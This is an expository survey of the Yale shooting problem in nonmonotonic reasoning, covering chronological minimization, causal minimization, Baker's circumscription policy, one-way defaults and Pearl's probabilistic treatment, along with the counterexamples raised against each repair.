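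In the intended model, the first attempt succeeds and the second fails because A is now on top of B. In another minimal model, the first attempt fails for no reason and the second succeeds. The middle axiom is equivalent to "a1 and a2 are not both true", so swapping the numbers 1 and 2 leaves the theory unchanged. Every model in which the first attempt succeeds therefore has a mirror image in which the second does, and no method based only on the models of these sentences can select the intended one. McCarthy concluded that a solution must either depend on which side of the arrow a formula is on or use a notation that states causes explicitly.

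By 1986 Shoham had a logic designed around chronologically minimal models, and Lifschitz had a version of circumscription that minimizes abnormality one point at a time in an order the user specifies. Both could handle examples of this kind. In the last step of their argument, Hanks and McDermott argued that a researcher first decides, on separate grounds, which models are right, and then looks for a formula that selects them. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," they wrote, and the formula adds little to our understanding of it. They would have valued the formulas more if people could use them to derive conclusions they had not foreseen. In practice, the consequences of circumscribing a large theory were hard to work out and often unwelcome, and the circumscription axioms ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations" on the actual theory.

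This charge is fair against a formula devised to give one story its known ending, but weaker against a preference that is stated once and then gives the right answers for stories nobody had in mind. McCarthy wanted a standard policy of this kind, so that the conclusions would depend only on which facts a program takes into account, but he did not yet have one. He thought giving earlier actions priority would work for programs of limited scope, but people also reason about the past from the present.

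### McDermott's break with logicism

McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic in artificial intelligence. *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott 1982) gives the example of a program called Dudley that plans to rescue Nell, who is tied to a railway track. Once the plan is in its database, Dudley infers that Nell is no longer in danger. This removes the reason for the plan, so Dudley deletes it, and Nell is in danger again. McDermott argued that no amount of programming could fix this, because the underlying logic did not specify the right inference. He wanted a logic he could check his programs against.

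Five years later, in *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) rejected the wider programme. He criticized a 1978 paper by Patrick Hayes, known as the Naive Physics Manifesto, which had called for an all-out effort to write down commonsense knowledge in first-order logic without waiting for programs that would use it. McDermott called this approach logicism. It assumes that researchers can state what people know separately from how they use it, and that much of thinking is deduction from such statements. McDermott now held that the second assumption was false. One of his examples was inferring what caused an empty soda cup to be there, which is a guess at an explanation and does not follow from the premises.

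He also considered several defences of logicism, including the claim that nonmonotonic logic extends deduction to cover the rest of reasoning. He used the shooting problem as evidence against this defence, and the problem bears only on this one. Even if every nonmonotonic logic had given the right answer about Fred, the inference from the soda cup would still not have been a deduction.

Jon Doyle, who had developed nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so the inferences it should draw depend on its aims as well as its beliefs. On this view a default is a preference for making a certain assumption, which fits Hanks and McDermott's claim that the preference is the real theory. But Doyle thought researchers could and should formalize preferences before writing programs,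 and that McDermott was too pessimistic about this. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) compared McDermott to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasons. They thought he had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic.

McCarthy was unmoved, and in October 1986 he reported in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* that his group had produced two new formalisms that solved the problem of Fred's death. He expected that McDermott could find new problems if he tried, and might be lucky enough to find one that took years to solve.

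### Is the anomalous model really wrong?

Unlike everyone else in this dispute, Patrick Hayes did not assume that the gun ought to stay loaded. In January 1998, in a debate published in the electronic journal ETAI, he wrote that the Yale shooting problem had never seemed like a problem to him. According to the axioms, three things happen and the outcome is unusual, but the logic doesn't determine whether the second or the third event was responsible. In his view, this seems wrong only because the events are named "wait" and "shoot". If the second event had been the shooting and the third the waiting, nobody would object to blaming the second. He also thought it was a misuse of "abnormal" to apply it to a shot that kills someone.

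Murray Shanahan replied that Hayes had confused the Yale shooting scenario with the Hanks-McDermott problem. The scenario is a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and shoots, and these actions have certain effects. The Hanks-McDermott problem is a difficulty that certain solutions to the frame problem run into, and the story is one example of it. Any solution to the frame problem should handle the story, and several early ones could not.

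Hayes answered that this was ambiguous (Shanahan and Hayes 1998). If "the scenario" means the usual axioms, he saw no reason why a solution should handle them, because they contain nothing about waiting, and leaving something out of a description does not mean that nothing happened. He imagined a gun with a wick that has to be soaked in acetone shortly before firing. If its owner waits too long, it is no longer ready to fire, so waiting unloads it even though it satisfies all the axioms. People are sure that an ordinary gun stays loaded because they know that bullets are solid and do not pass through metal. They would be much less sure about a paper gun with an ice bullet. Hayes wanted researchers to represent that knowledge instead of looking for a general principle that would make it unnecessary.

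He was right that the axioms permit such a gun. Hanks and McDermott themselves remarked that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. But they circumscribed Ab so that an action would change nothing unless the axioms implied that it did, and the result did not have that property. The formalism therefore failed by their own standard, whether or not a real gun would stay loaded. Hayes in effect agreed, since he took the example to show that this style of axiomatization could not be made to work.

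Hector Geffner, who worked on default reasoning, offered a reason for rejecting the anomalous model that requires no knowledge of guns. In control theory, the causality principle says that an action cannot affect the past. Geffner applied this principle to beliefs. If an action comes from outside the system that a model describes, adding it to the story should not change what one believes about earlier times. After "load, wait", one believes that the gun is loaded. When "shoot" is added, the anomalous model violates the principle by removing the belief that the gun was loaded before the shot.

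Hayes objected that people revise their beliefs about the past all the time. Someone who finds a hot cup of coffee in an empty house infers that somebody was there recently. Likewise, if a person takes a loaded gun behind a curtain, then comes back and pulls the trigger without effect, an onlooker will conclude that the person unloaded it. Geffner, David Poole and Judea Pearl each replied that these inferences come from observations, not actions. In Pearl's example, we may infer from a wet driveway that it rained, but we should not infer rain if we poured the water ourselves. Ordinary logic does not distinguish the two cases, because its implications work in both directions.

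Hayes doubted that anyone could separate acting from observing so sharply, since people constantly monitor their own actions. The distinction still explains why his curtain example differs from the shooting story. The onlooker sees that the gun failed to fire, whereas Hanks and McDermott's axioms include no observation after the shot. If we add the observation that Fred is alive in S3, the axioms imply that the gun was not loaded in S2. It must therefore have become unloaded during the wait, so the anomalous model becomes the right one.

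## Repairs that postpone change, and the cases that defeated them

An obvious repair for the shooting story is to prefer models in which changes happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott had identified this as the preference their logics lacked, and Hanks had written a program that applied it by working out, from past to future, how long each fact lasts. At the 1986 conference where Hanks and McDermott presented the problem, Yoav Shoham, Henry Kautz and Vladimir Lifschitz each presented a logic that could express the preference.

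### Comparing models at the first difference

Number the actions in a story 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Abₖ(M) be the set of fluents that are abnormal with respect to action k in model M. Chronological minimization prefers model M to model N if there is some k for which

- Abᵢ(M) = Abᵢ(N) for every i smaller than k, and
- Abₖ(M) is a proper subset of Abₖ(N).

To compare two models, we find the earliest action at which their abnormalities differ and prefer the model with fewer abnormalities there, regardless of what happens later. A model is chronologically minimal if the axioms have no model preferable to it, and a conclusion follows if it is true in every chronologically minimal model.

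In the shooting story, action 1 is loading, action 2 is waiting and action 3 is shooting. The abnormality sets are ∅, ∅ and {Alive} for the intended model, and ∅, {Loaded} and ∅ for the anomalous model. They first differ at action 2, where only the anomalous model has an abnormality, so the intended model is preferable and Fred dies. The intended model's abnormality at the shot, which kept ordinary circumscription from ruling out the anomalous model, does not affect this preference because it comes after the first difference.

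The preference also handles the variants that defeated other repairs. It makes no difference if Fred both dies and falls over, because what happens before the shot already determines which model is preferred. If someone orders Fred to empty the gun, the model in which he lives to carry out the order is preferred to the one in which he dies during the wait.

Sometimes neither model is preferable. If a bullet will kill either Fred or the man beside him, but not both, the two models first differ at the shot, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other. Both models are therefore minimal, and the theory correctly leaves open who dies.

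### Three ways to express the preference

Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, used numbered moments of time instead of situations, and wrote Clip(t, f) to mean that fact f stops being true at time t. Let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of clippings in models M₁ and M₂. M₁ is at least as good as M₂ if, for every t and f,

(t, f) ∈ C₁ → (t, f) ∈ C₂ ∨ ∃t′ ∃f′ [t′ < t ∧ (t′, f′) ∈ C₂ ∧ (t′, f′) ∉ C₁]

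M₁ may therefore contain a clipping that M₂ lacks, but only if M₂ contains an earlier clipping that M₁ lacks. The two models must also agree on everything except which facts hold and when they stop holding. Kautz stated that when one model is strictly better than another, it has fewer clippings at the first time their clippings differ. He also wrote a second-order formula, similar to McCarthy's circumscription formula, and used it to prove that the victim is dead just after the shot. In *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986), McCarthy likewise reduced Shoham's version of chronological minimization to a short second-order formula. He added that he knew of no preference among models that could not be stated this way.

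Kautz pointed out that there may be no minimal model. Suppose we know only that a parked car will be gone someday. For every model in which it disappears, there is a better one in which it disappears later, so no model is minimal and Kautz's formula becomes inconsistent. The remedy is to name the unknown time, for example T, and state that the car disappears at T. The definition only compares models that differ solely in what holds and when it stops, so it no longer compares models that give T different values.

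Lifschitz (1986), in *Pointwise Circumscription*, replaced the comparison of whole sets of abnormalities with a separate test at each point, which in the shooting story is a combination of a fluent, an action and a situation. A model passes the test at a point if the abnormality there cannot be removed. If all other abnormalities have to stay as they are, the anomalous model passes, because a gun that stayed loaded during the wait would kill Fred when fired, and that would require a new abnormality.

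The user can also give earlier points priority, so that when we test a point, later abnormalities can change while earlier ones stay fixed. The anomalous model now fails the test, because we can keep the gun loaded during the wait and let Fred's death become the abnormality instead. The intended model passes, because Fred could survive the shot only if the gun had come unloaded earlier. This temporal order is not built into Lifschitz's method, and the user could specify a different one. A later paper, *Pointwise Circumscription in Description Logics*, applies tests of this kind to descriptions of classes and their members.

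Shoham (1986), in *Chronological Ignorance*, proposed minimizing what a reasoner knows instead of what happens. Shoham's longer article, *Chronological ignorance* (1988), contains a logic of each kind and treats the knowledge-based one as more general. In that logic, □ marks what the reasoner knows and ◇ marks what is possible given that knowledge. The preferred models are those in which the reasoner knows as little as possible at each moment, with earlier moments considered before later ones.

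Tın and Akman (1997), in *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*, applied Shoham's logic to the shooting story. In simplified notation, one of their axioms is

□Alive(t) ∧ ◇¬Fires(t) ∧ ◇Air(t) → □Alive(t + 1)

If the reasoner knows that Fred is alive at time t, and does not know that anyone fires the gun or that there is no air, then it knows that Fred is alive at t + 1. Nobody has to state that there is air. *Efficient reasoning about rich temporal domains*, also by Shoham, therefore offers the logic as a solution to an instance of the qualification problem, the problem of listing every condition that a rule depends on.

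In Tın and Akman's version, someone loads the gun at time 0 and fires it at time 2. Until time 2 the reasoner knows of no shot and nothing that would empty the gun, so Fred stays alive and the gun stays loaded. At time 2 the reasoner knows that someone fires a loaded gun, and Fred dies. Each rule's conditions concern an earlier time than its conclusion, so the reasoner can work forward without revising anything. Shoham called theories of this form causal theories and gave an algorithm for computing what follows from them. But the axiom about Fred is a frame axiom for a single fluent, and the gun needs its own. Minimizing knowledge removes the need to list exceptions to these axioms, but someone still has to write the axioms.

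### The stolen car

Kautz himself described a case that defeats this preference, at the end of the paper in which he proposed it. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning, and later looks out of his office window and finds that it is gone. Suppose that three uneventful periods have passed. Something must have changed during one of them:

| When the car disappears | After period 1 | After period 2 | After period 3 | Abnormalities in periods 1, 2, 3 |
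|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | gone | gone | gone | {Parked}, ∅, ∅ |
| Period 2 | parked | gone | gone | ∅, {Parked}, ∅ |
| Period 3 (preferred) | parked | parked | gone | ∅, ∅, {Parked} |

Chronological minimization implies that the car disappeared in period 3. Dividing time more finely makes this conclusion more precise without adding any evidence for it. In Kautz's version, the owner learns at time 1000 that the car is gone, and minimization implies that it was there until the last possible moment. Kautz objected that somebody could have stolen the car five minutes after the owner parked it, and that the owner had no reason to think it vanished five seconds before he looked.

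Ordinary circumscription gives a better answer. Each of the three models has an abnormality that the others lack, so all three are minimal, and we can conclude only that the car disappeared at some point. As with the Nixon diamond, it is right to leave several outcomes open. The preference for later change removes an unwanted model from the shooting story, but here it removes two reasonable ones.

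Shoham's and Lifschitz's versions have the same problem. In Shoham's, the reasoner knows as little as possible at each moment, so it knows of no theft until the last period. Lifschitz's uses a pointwise test, and if the test lets later abnormalities change, a theft in period 1 or 2 can be removed by moving it to a later period. Only the model with the theft in period 3 passes.

Naming the time of the disappearance T, as with the car that will be gone someday, would avoid the mistake. Kautz's definition would not compare models with different values of T, so all three would be minimal. But whoever writes the axioms would first have to notice that the story contains an unexplained change and then treat it specially, which a general rule about inertia was meant to make unnecessary.

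The shooting story has this problem too if we observe that Fred is alive after the shot, which means the gun must have come unloaded during the wait. If the wait lasts ten hours and each hour counts as a separate action, chronological minimization implies that the gun came unloaded in the tenth hour.

### The Stanford murder mystery

The conclusion about the car is unjustified, but it could be true. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, described a story in which the method gives a far less plausible answer. They worked at Stanford, and the story became known as the Stanford murder mystery. Fred is alive at the start, and nothing is said about whether the gun is loaded. Someone shoots at Fred and then waits, and after the wait Fred is dead. Besides the frame axiom, the theory contains

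Holds(Alive, S0)

Holds(Loaded, s) → ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))

¬Holds(Alive, Result(Wait, Result(Shoot, S0)))

People conclude that the gun was loaded and that the shot killed Fred. Chronological minimization leads to a different conclusion:

| | Gun at the start | Fred after the shot | Fred after the wait | Change in Fred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | loaded | dead | dead | during the shot |
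| Preferred model | unloaded | alive | dead | during the wait |

The models first differ at the shot, where Alive is abnormal in the intended model and nothing is abnormal in the other. The method therefore selects the model in which Fred survives the shot. The second axiom then implies that the gun was not loaded, and Fred dies during the wait for no reason. The theory contains a rule that would explain his death, but that rule does not apply in the preferred model.

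Ordinary circumscription does not solve this mystery either, because it does not determine whether Fred died during the shot or during the wait. Baker and Ginsberg also considered reversing the preference for stories like this one, so that changes happen as early as possible. Fred then dies when the shot is fired, but it still does not follow that the gun was loaded, because he dies just as early in a model where the gun is unloaded and he dies for no reason. If we applied the reversed preference to the other stories, the car would disappear in the first period and the gun in the original shooting story would again unload itself.

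The murder mystery became a standard test. *PMON+ Fluent Logic* (1996), a report from Linköping University, lists it with the Yale shooting problem among its benchmark examples.

### Predicting and explaining

Chronological minimization suits prediction. When the known facts concern the start of a story, every later change should follow from an action and its effect axiom. A model that avoids an early change the axioms do not require is more sensible than one that includes it, even if avoiding that change leads to others later. This is why the gun should stay loaded, even though Fred then dies.

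The car owner and the detective instead know something about the end of the story and want to find out what led to it. The observation shows that something changed earlier, and the preference places that change as close to the observation as the axioms allow. But the fact that a change could have happened late is no evidence that it did. Kautz thought that ordering changes by time often works because the order of time reflects the order of physical causation. He concluded that the remedy was a richer theory of causation.

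These examples also bear on Hanks and McDermott's claim that the preference was the real theory of reasoning and the formula expressing it added little. The preference itself gives the wrong answer about the car, so expressing it in a better formula would not help.

The method works when the story describes the start completely, includes all the actions, gives them definite effects that come after their causes, and contains no later observations. If any of these conditions fails, the method can yield conclusions that the story doesn't support. If someone shoots at Fred and we don't know whether the gun was loaded or what happened to him, Kautz's version implies that the gun was unloaded, because Fred's survival involves no change. If someone tosses a coin that was lying heads up, the method implies that it lands heads up again, because that involves the least change, although it could just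 as well land tails up.

According to the *Handbook of Knowledge Representation*, Erik Sandewall later established upper and lower bounds on the classes of problems for which several such methods give exactly the intended conclusions. A published discussion of Amir's *Point-Sensitive Circumscription* cites Doherty and Łukaszewicz's result that pointwise circumscription matches one form of chronological minimization only for a class of problems that excludes later observations.

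One could accept these limits and use a different procedure for explanation. Shanahan (1989), in *Prediction Is Deduction but Explanation Is Abduction*, proposed writing every causal law in the form "effect if cause" and using the same laws for both prediction and explanation. We predict by deducing the effects of known causes, and we explain by abduction, which means looking for a hypothesis that, together with the laws, would imply what we observed.

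In the murder mystery, the hypothesis that the gun was loaded, together with the law about shots, implies that Fred is dead. There is no law that waiting kills people, so an unexplained death during the wait cannot serve as an explanation. For the stolen car, we need a law that a stolen car is no longer where it was parked. A theft in any of the three periods would then explain its absence, and nothing favours the last period. A version of the stolen car problem hosted by SWI-Prolog, an implementation of the logic programming language Prolog, likewise classifies it as abduction. *Explanation and Prediction* (Poole 1989) also treats the two as separate activities and proposes an architecture that combines them. *Explanation in the Situation Calculus* (Shanahan 1993) argues that researchers had neglected explanation, although planning and diagnosis both depend on it.

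Baker and Ginsberg thought it extremely unlikely that practical problems would divide cleanly into prediction and explanation. Suppose Fred survives a shot and someone fires the same gun again without reloading it. To predict the result, we first have to explain why he survived. The gun was probably unloaded, in which case he will survive again. This example does not refute Shanahan's proposal, because we can use abduction to explain the first shot and then deduce what the second will do. But the two procedures have to work together, and neither can rely on a preference for late changes.

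Both procedures depend on laws that state what causes what. Baker and Ginsberg observed that a theory with such laws already gives the right answer to the murder mystery if it minimizes the number of causal connections. A loaded gun is the only explanation of Fred's death that does not require a new causal rule. Their own solution also gives the right answer by making abnormality depend on what is true in a situation rather than on the actions that led to it.

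## Repairs that bring in causes or hold situations fixed

If a theory states what causes what, circumscription can minimize the causes instead of the changes. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, and Haugh (1987), in *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection*, each proposed this for the shooting story. Neither proposal needed a special rule about the order of time.

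### Minimizing causes

Lifschitz described actions with two predicates. Causes(a, f, v) means that action a, if it succeeds, gives fluent f the value v. Precond(f, a) means that a succeeds only if f holds. Slightly simplified, the shooting story needs four statements:

Causes(Load, Loaded, true)

Causes(Shoot, Loaded, false)

Causes(Shoot, Alive, false)

Precond(Loaded, Shoot)

Two general laws connect these statements to situations. When an action succeeds, each fluent it affects takes the value the action causes it to have. In all other cases, a fluent keeps its value. We then circumscribe Causes and Precond and let Holds vary.

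Nothing in the story requires any further causes, so a minimal model contains only these. Waiting therefore has no effects, the gun is still loaded in S2, and Fred dies. The anomalous model needs an extra cause, Causes(Wait, Loaded, false), without eliminating any other. Under the original axioms, Fred's survival eliminated the abnormality of his death, which offset the abnormality of the gun becoming unloaded. But Causes(Shoot, Alive, false) does not mention a situation. It is true whether or not anyone ever fires a loaded gun, so Fred's survival does not make the set of causes any smaller.

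In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) presented Lifschitz's version to general readers and summed it up as the assumption that "nothing happens without a reason". He thought the method would need further modification. Haugh distinguished potential causes from determined causes. Minimizing potential causes was enough for prediction but gave an unusual notion of persistence, while minimizing determined causes gave the results people expect from inertia.

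According to Baker and Ginsberg, Hanks and McDermott objected that these descriptions of causality were not at all intuitive, although nonmonotonic logic was supposed to let people state inertia intuitively. The objection is weak for the shooting story, since most people would describe a gun by saying what firing it does.

A more serious difficulty appears if the theory has a second fluent, Dead, and a constraint that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. We would like to conclude that shooting causes Dead to become true. If the gun is unloaded at the start, however, there are at least two ways to complete the list of causes:

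- Shooting causes Dead to become true.
- Loading causes Alive to become false and Dead to become true.

With the second list, Fred is already dead by the time the gun is loaded. No shot changes Dead, so shooting need not be a cause of it. Neither list contains the other, so both are minimal, and the theory no longer implies that Fred survives the loading. Baker and Ginsberg wrote in 1989 that none of the suggested remedies was completely satisfactory. Later researchers returned to the problem with causal laws designed for indirect effects.

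Lifschitz's laws also give an odd answer about the stolen car. If the only events are three periods of waiting, the car can disappear only if Causes(Wait, Parked, false) holds. Waiting then removes the car whenever it succeeds, and nothing prevents it from succeeding the first time, so the car disappears in the first period. Chronological minimization had it disappear in the last, and the evidence supports neither conclusion.

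### Events that happen for a reason

White (2018), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, argues that the trouble with the anomalous history is that one fact in it, that the gun is unloaded after the wait, has no explanation, rather than that too much changes. Every other fact is either an effect of an action or carried over from the previous moment.

White also objects that which history minimizes change depends on the choice of language. Two languages can describe the same histories with different basic fluents, so a change in one basic fluent in the first language may correspond to several changes in the second. A suitable choice of basic fluents can therefore make any history the preferred one. An explanation, however, should still be an explanation when translated into another language.

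Lynn Stein and Leora Morgenstern had already built a formalism around reasons, called motivated action theory, and published the full version in 1994. Morgenstern summarizes its principle as preferring models in which events happen for a reason. Loading, waiting and shooting are part of the story. The gun could become unloaded during the wait only if somebody unloaded it, and nobody in the story has a reason to. The preferred model therefore leaves out the unloading, and Fred dies. If someone orders Fred to empty the gun, and the theory includes a rule that he obeys such orders when he is alive, the order is a reason and the gun ends up empty.

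The principle also works for the stolen car puzzle. Nothing in the story gives a reason for a theft in any of the three periods, so there is no basis for preferring one period to another.

But a preference about events does not by itself determine which fluents persist. The argument about the gun works only if the theory also says that a loaded gun stays loaded until somebody unloads or fires it. Whoever writes the theory therefore has to list every kind of event that can end each fluent, though this is less work than writing a frame axiom for every pair of an action and a fluent. Morgenstern herself later argued that virtually all research on the frame problem had been fundamentally flawed and that the problem remained unsolved.

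### Baker's change of policy

Andrew Baker kept McCarthy's frame axiom and still minimized abnormality, but he changed what may vary during the minimization. He presented the idea at a conference in 1989 and revised it for *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus* (1991).

Under McCarthy's policy, Result is fixed and Holds varies, so S2 is always the situation that waiting leads to, and we compare models by changing what is true in S2. Baker instead fixed what is true in each situation and compared models by changing which situation an action leads to. In the circumscription formula, an alternative Result′ replaces the alternative Holds′.

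Baker also required that every consistent combination of fluents be true in some situation. The fluents Alive and Loaded have four combinations, so there are at least four situations. In one of them, called s*, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded.

Axiom 3 makes Alive abnormal with respect to a shot fired in s*, whether or not s* occurs in the story. Every model therefore contains Ab(Alive, Shoot, s*). In the anomalous model, waiting in S1 leads to a situation in which the gun is unloaded, which adds Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). We can remove this abnormality by making the wait lead to s* instead. Fred then dies from the shot, but his death adds no new abnormality, because Ab(Alive, Shoot, s*) was already in the model. The anomalous model therefore has an unnecessary abnormality, like the model with the green block, and is not minimal.

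The requirement that situations exist is essential. Without it, a model in which the gun starts unloaded could lack any situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Loading the gun would then have to lead to a situation where he is dead, the same unwanted outcome that causal minimization allowed. This is abnormal, but the model can still be minimal because it contains no better situation for loading to lead to. Once such a situation has to exist, loading can lead to it, and this model is ruled out.

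A reviewer of Hanks and McDermott's journal article had already noticed that the anomalous model loses its advantage once such situations exist.

Baker and Ginsberg objected that letting a function vary conflicts with the usual assumption that different names refer to different things, and makes the method hard to implement. They left Result alone and moved the abnormality instead. In their version, a state is a list of the values of the fluents, such as [alive, loaded], and

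Ab(f, a, s) ∧ Describes(s, v) → AbState(f, a, v)

where Describes(s, v) means that state v is the state of the world in situation s. A further axiom says that each state describes some situation. They then minimized AbState. The shot is abnormal in the state [alive, loaded] in every model, so the wait can be normal at no extra cost. The method also leaves the time of the car's disappearance open, because the abnormality is the same in whichever period the car goes: waiting is abnormal for Parked in the state where the car is parked.

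They tried the method on a harder example with three blocks, where a move can fail because something is on the block or at the destination. The existence axiom required a situation in which two blocks are in the same place, which contradicted the constraint that they cannot be. They weakened the axiom to cover only consistent states and added a predicate for inconsistent ones. They minimized this predicate first, then failures of actions, and then departures from inertia. Failures had to come before departures from inertia because otherwise minimization could eliminate every change by making every move fail.

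Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, note that Baker's method needs axioms listing what the domain contains and others about which situations exist. They conclude that the right circumscription policy depends on the domain. Baker and Ginsberg also described the requirements that states be complete and that the user define Describes as fairly restrictive.

Baker's method can also fail when actions have uncertain outcomes, as G. N. Kartha showed with counterexamples in 1994. Suppose, for example, that someone drops a pin onto a chessboard, and that under the axiom for this action the pin then touches a white square, a black square or both. Before the drop it touches neither, so if it lands across a border, two fluents change, and both are abnormal. Redirecting Result to a situation in which the pin touches only white removes one of these abnormalities. Minimization therefore implies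 that the pin never lands across a border, although the axiom allows it. Changing what varies does not help, because the method still selects the outcome with less change. Kartha later proved that Baker's approach gives the expected results for prediction when every action has a definite outcome.

### Rules that work in one direction

The anomalous model depends on using the effect axiom in reverse, to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. A rule that allows inference only from cause to effect would block this step.

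Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Hanks and McDermott never tested the frame default, Reiter's 1980 inertia default. They tested a default about abnormality instead, so their argument did not show that Reiter's rule was unusable.

That is true, but the rule would have failed too if they had combined it with an ordinary effect axiom:

Holds(Loaded, s) → ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))

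Suppose we guess that the gun is unloaded in S2 and that Fred is alive in S3. Fred is alive in S2, and his survival is consistent with the guess, so the frame default yields that he is alive in S3. The contrapositive of the effect axiom then implies that the gun is unloaded in S2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded. We have derived our guess, so the anomalous extension remains.

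It disappears if we replace the implication with an inference rule, which in default logic is a default without justifications:

Holds(Loaded, s) / ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))

We can conclude that the shot kills Fred if we believe the gun is loaded, but we can't conclude anything about the gun from the belief that Fred is alive. So if we again guess that the gun is unloaded in S2, nothing supports the guess. The frame default keeps the gun loaded, the rule yields Fred's death, and there is only one extension.

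In 1988, Paul Morris put the one-way step into inertia instead. His default was of the form

Holds(f, s) : ¬Ab(f, a, s) / Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Such a default is called non-normal because its justification differs from its conclusion. It replaces axiom 4, so a change no longer implies an abnormality. In the shooting story, nothing implies Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1), so the default keeps the gun loaded. Axiom 3 then implies that Alive is abnormal with respect to the shot, which blocks the default from keeping Fred alive.

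Michael Gelfond obtained the same effect in autoepistemic logic, a logic of what a reasoner believes, in which L means "it is believed that". His change to the frame axiom was to write ¬L Ab in place of ¬Ab:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬L Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

This is still an implication, so its contrapositive still holds. But if the gun becomes unloaded, the contrapositive implies only that the reasoner *believes* Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). In this logic, a belief has to follow from the premises, and nothing implies that the wait was abnormal, so the anomalous set of beliefs is not acceptable.

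Morris complained that theories of this kind fail when a surprising observation is added. If we learn that Fred is alive after the shot, axiom 3 implies that the gun was not loaded in S2. But nothing implies that Loaded was abnormal with respect to the wait, so it still follows by default that the gun was loaded. Every consistent guess at an extension leads to this contradiction. An inconsistent guess also fails, because it contradicts every justification and so prevents the defaults from applying. The theory therefore has no extension. Hanks and McDermott's version handles the observation correctly, because axiom 4 allows the backward reasoning needed here, which is the same reasoning that produces the anomalous model.

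Hudson Turner found another fault in Morris's version, which Vo and Foo describe as unsoundness. The fault appears when we don't know whether the gun is loaded at the start and someone immediately fires it at Fred. Nothing implies that the shot is abnormal, so the default implies that Fred survives. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun was unloaded, even though we had no information about whether it was.

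Turner's own formulation, published in 1997, used one-way rules for effects and added defaults that complete the initial situation:

: Holds(f, S0) / Holds(f, S0)

: ¬Holds(f, S0) / ¬Holds(f, S0)

There are now two extensions, one in which the gun was loaded and Fred dies, and one in which it was unloaded and he lives. Turner also treated each known fact φ as a rule, ¬φ / false, which eliminates any extension that contains ¬φ. In the murder mystery, the observation that Fred is dead eliminates the extension in which the gun was unloaded, so it must have been loaded. The formulation recovers some explanations without reasoning backward, by considering each possible initial state and discarding those whose outcomes contradict the observations.

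This works only if the explanation lies in the initial situation. If we watch somebody load the gun and Fred still survives the shot, the observation rules out every possible initial situation, because all of them lead to his death. The same failure occurs in the stolen car problem. Vo and Foo raise both cases against Turner and call his formulation fairly ad hoc, since each added technique repairs a known fault.

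### How Reiter's default came back

By Lifschitz's account, the frame default looked unpromising in 1987. Nobody had used it to describe a particular domain, and no software could reason with it. The related idea of minimizing change had failed when tested. Some researchers had begun to generate the missing frame axioms directly from the effect axioms, which seemed to make defaults unnecessary.

In the same year, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux found a close connection between default logic and the programming language Prolog. Prolog has an operator called negation as failure, which succeeds if an attempt to prove something fails, so a rule that uses it works like a default. For example, "x is in the room afterwards if x was in the room before and we cannot show that x is out" expresses the frame default for being in a room. Researchers could now run examples that they used to have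 to work out by hand.

The connection to logic programming also changed how researchers wrote effect axioms. A logic program consists of rules with conditions and a conclusion, and it has no obvious place for an axiom that is an implication. To say that entering a room puts a person in it, researchers had to write a rule from entering to being in the room. The notation therefore supplied the one-way effects that Reiter's default needed, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

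In 1987 McCarthy observed that many practical programs used implications in only one direction, and he predicted that the need for this would be temporary. Yet in 2001 a version of the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the system for manoeuvring the Space Shuttle in orbit could still do its job after several of its parts had failed. Lifschitz considers the frame default fully exonerated by then. His claim holds for the default combined with one-way effects, but not for the default combined with the axioms of 1986, and it does not answer Morris's complaint about surprises.

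### Does probability remove the puzzle?

In 1987 Judea Pearl, who worked on probabilistic reasoning at UCLA, wrote the report *A Probabilistic Treatment of the Yale Shooting Problem*. Probability seems to offer an easy solution. Guns very rarely unload themselves, and shots from loaded guns usually kill, so Fred probably dies.

But these two statements do not imply that he does. Imagine 10,000 occasions on which somebody loads a gun and waits, and suppose that on 100 of them a shot follows. A shot from a loaded gun always kills, and a shot from an unloaded one never does. The gun stays loaded through the wait on 99% of all occasions, so it comes unloaded on 100. The number of victims depends on which 100 these are:

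| | Unloaded before a shot | Unloaded with no shot | Victims who survive, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading is independent of later shots | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Guns mostly come unloaded when a shot will follow | 98 | 2 | 98 |

Both rows agree with everything we said about guns. The second is a probabilistic counterpart of the anomalous model, in which the gun comes unloaded just when someone is about to fire it. To rule it out, we have to assume that whether the gun stays loaded does not depend on whether someone will shoot later. Then, given that Fred was alive before the shot,

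P(Fred survives) = P(loaded) × P(survives | loaded) + P(unloaded) × P(survives | unloaded)

where P(loaded) is simply the 99% chance that a gun stays loaded during a wait. With the figures above, Fred's chance of surviving is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 1%.

This assumption is close to Geffner's principle that adding a later action should not change beliefs about earlier times. Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes how to build such assumptions into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables stand for causal influences and conditional probabilities give their strength. For the shooting story, one arrow leads from the gun's earlier condition to its condition after the wait. Other arrows lead to Fred's survival from the gun's condition after the wait, the shot, and whether he was alive before it. No arrow leads from the shot back to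 the gun's earlier condition, and this absence plays the same role as the one-way rule in default logic.

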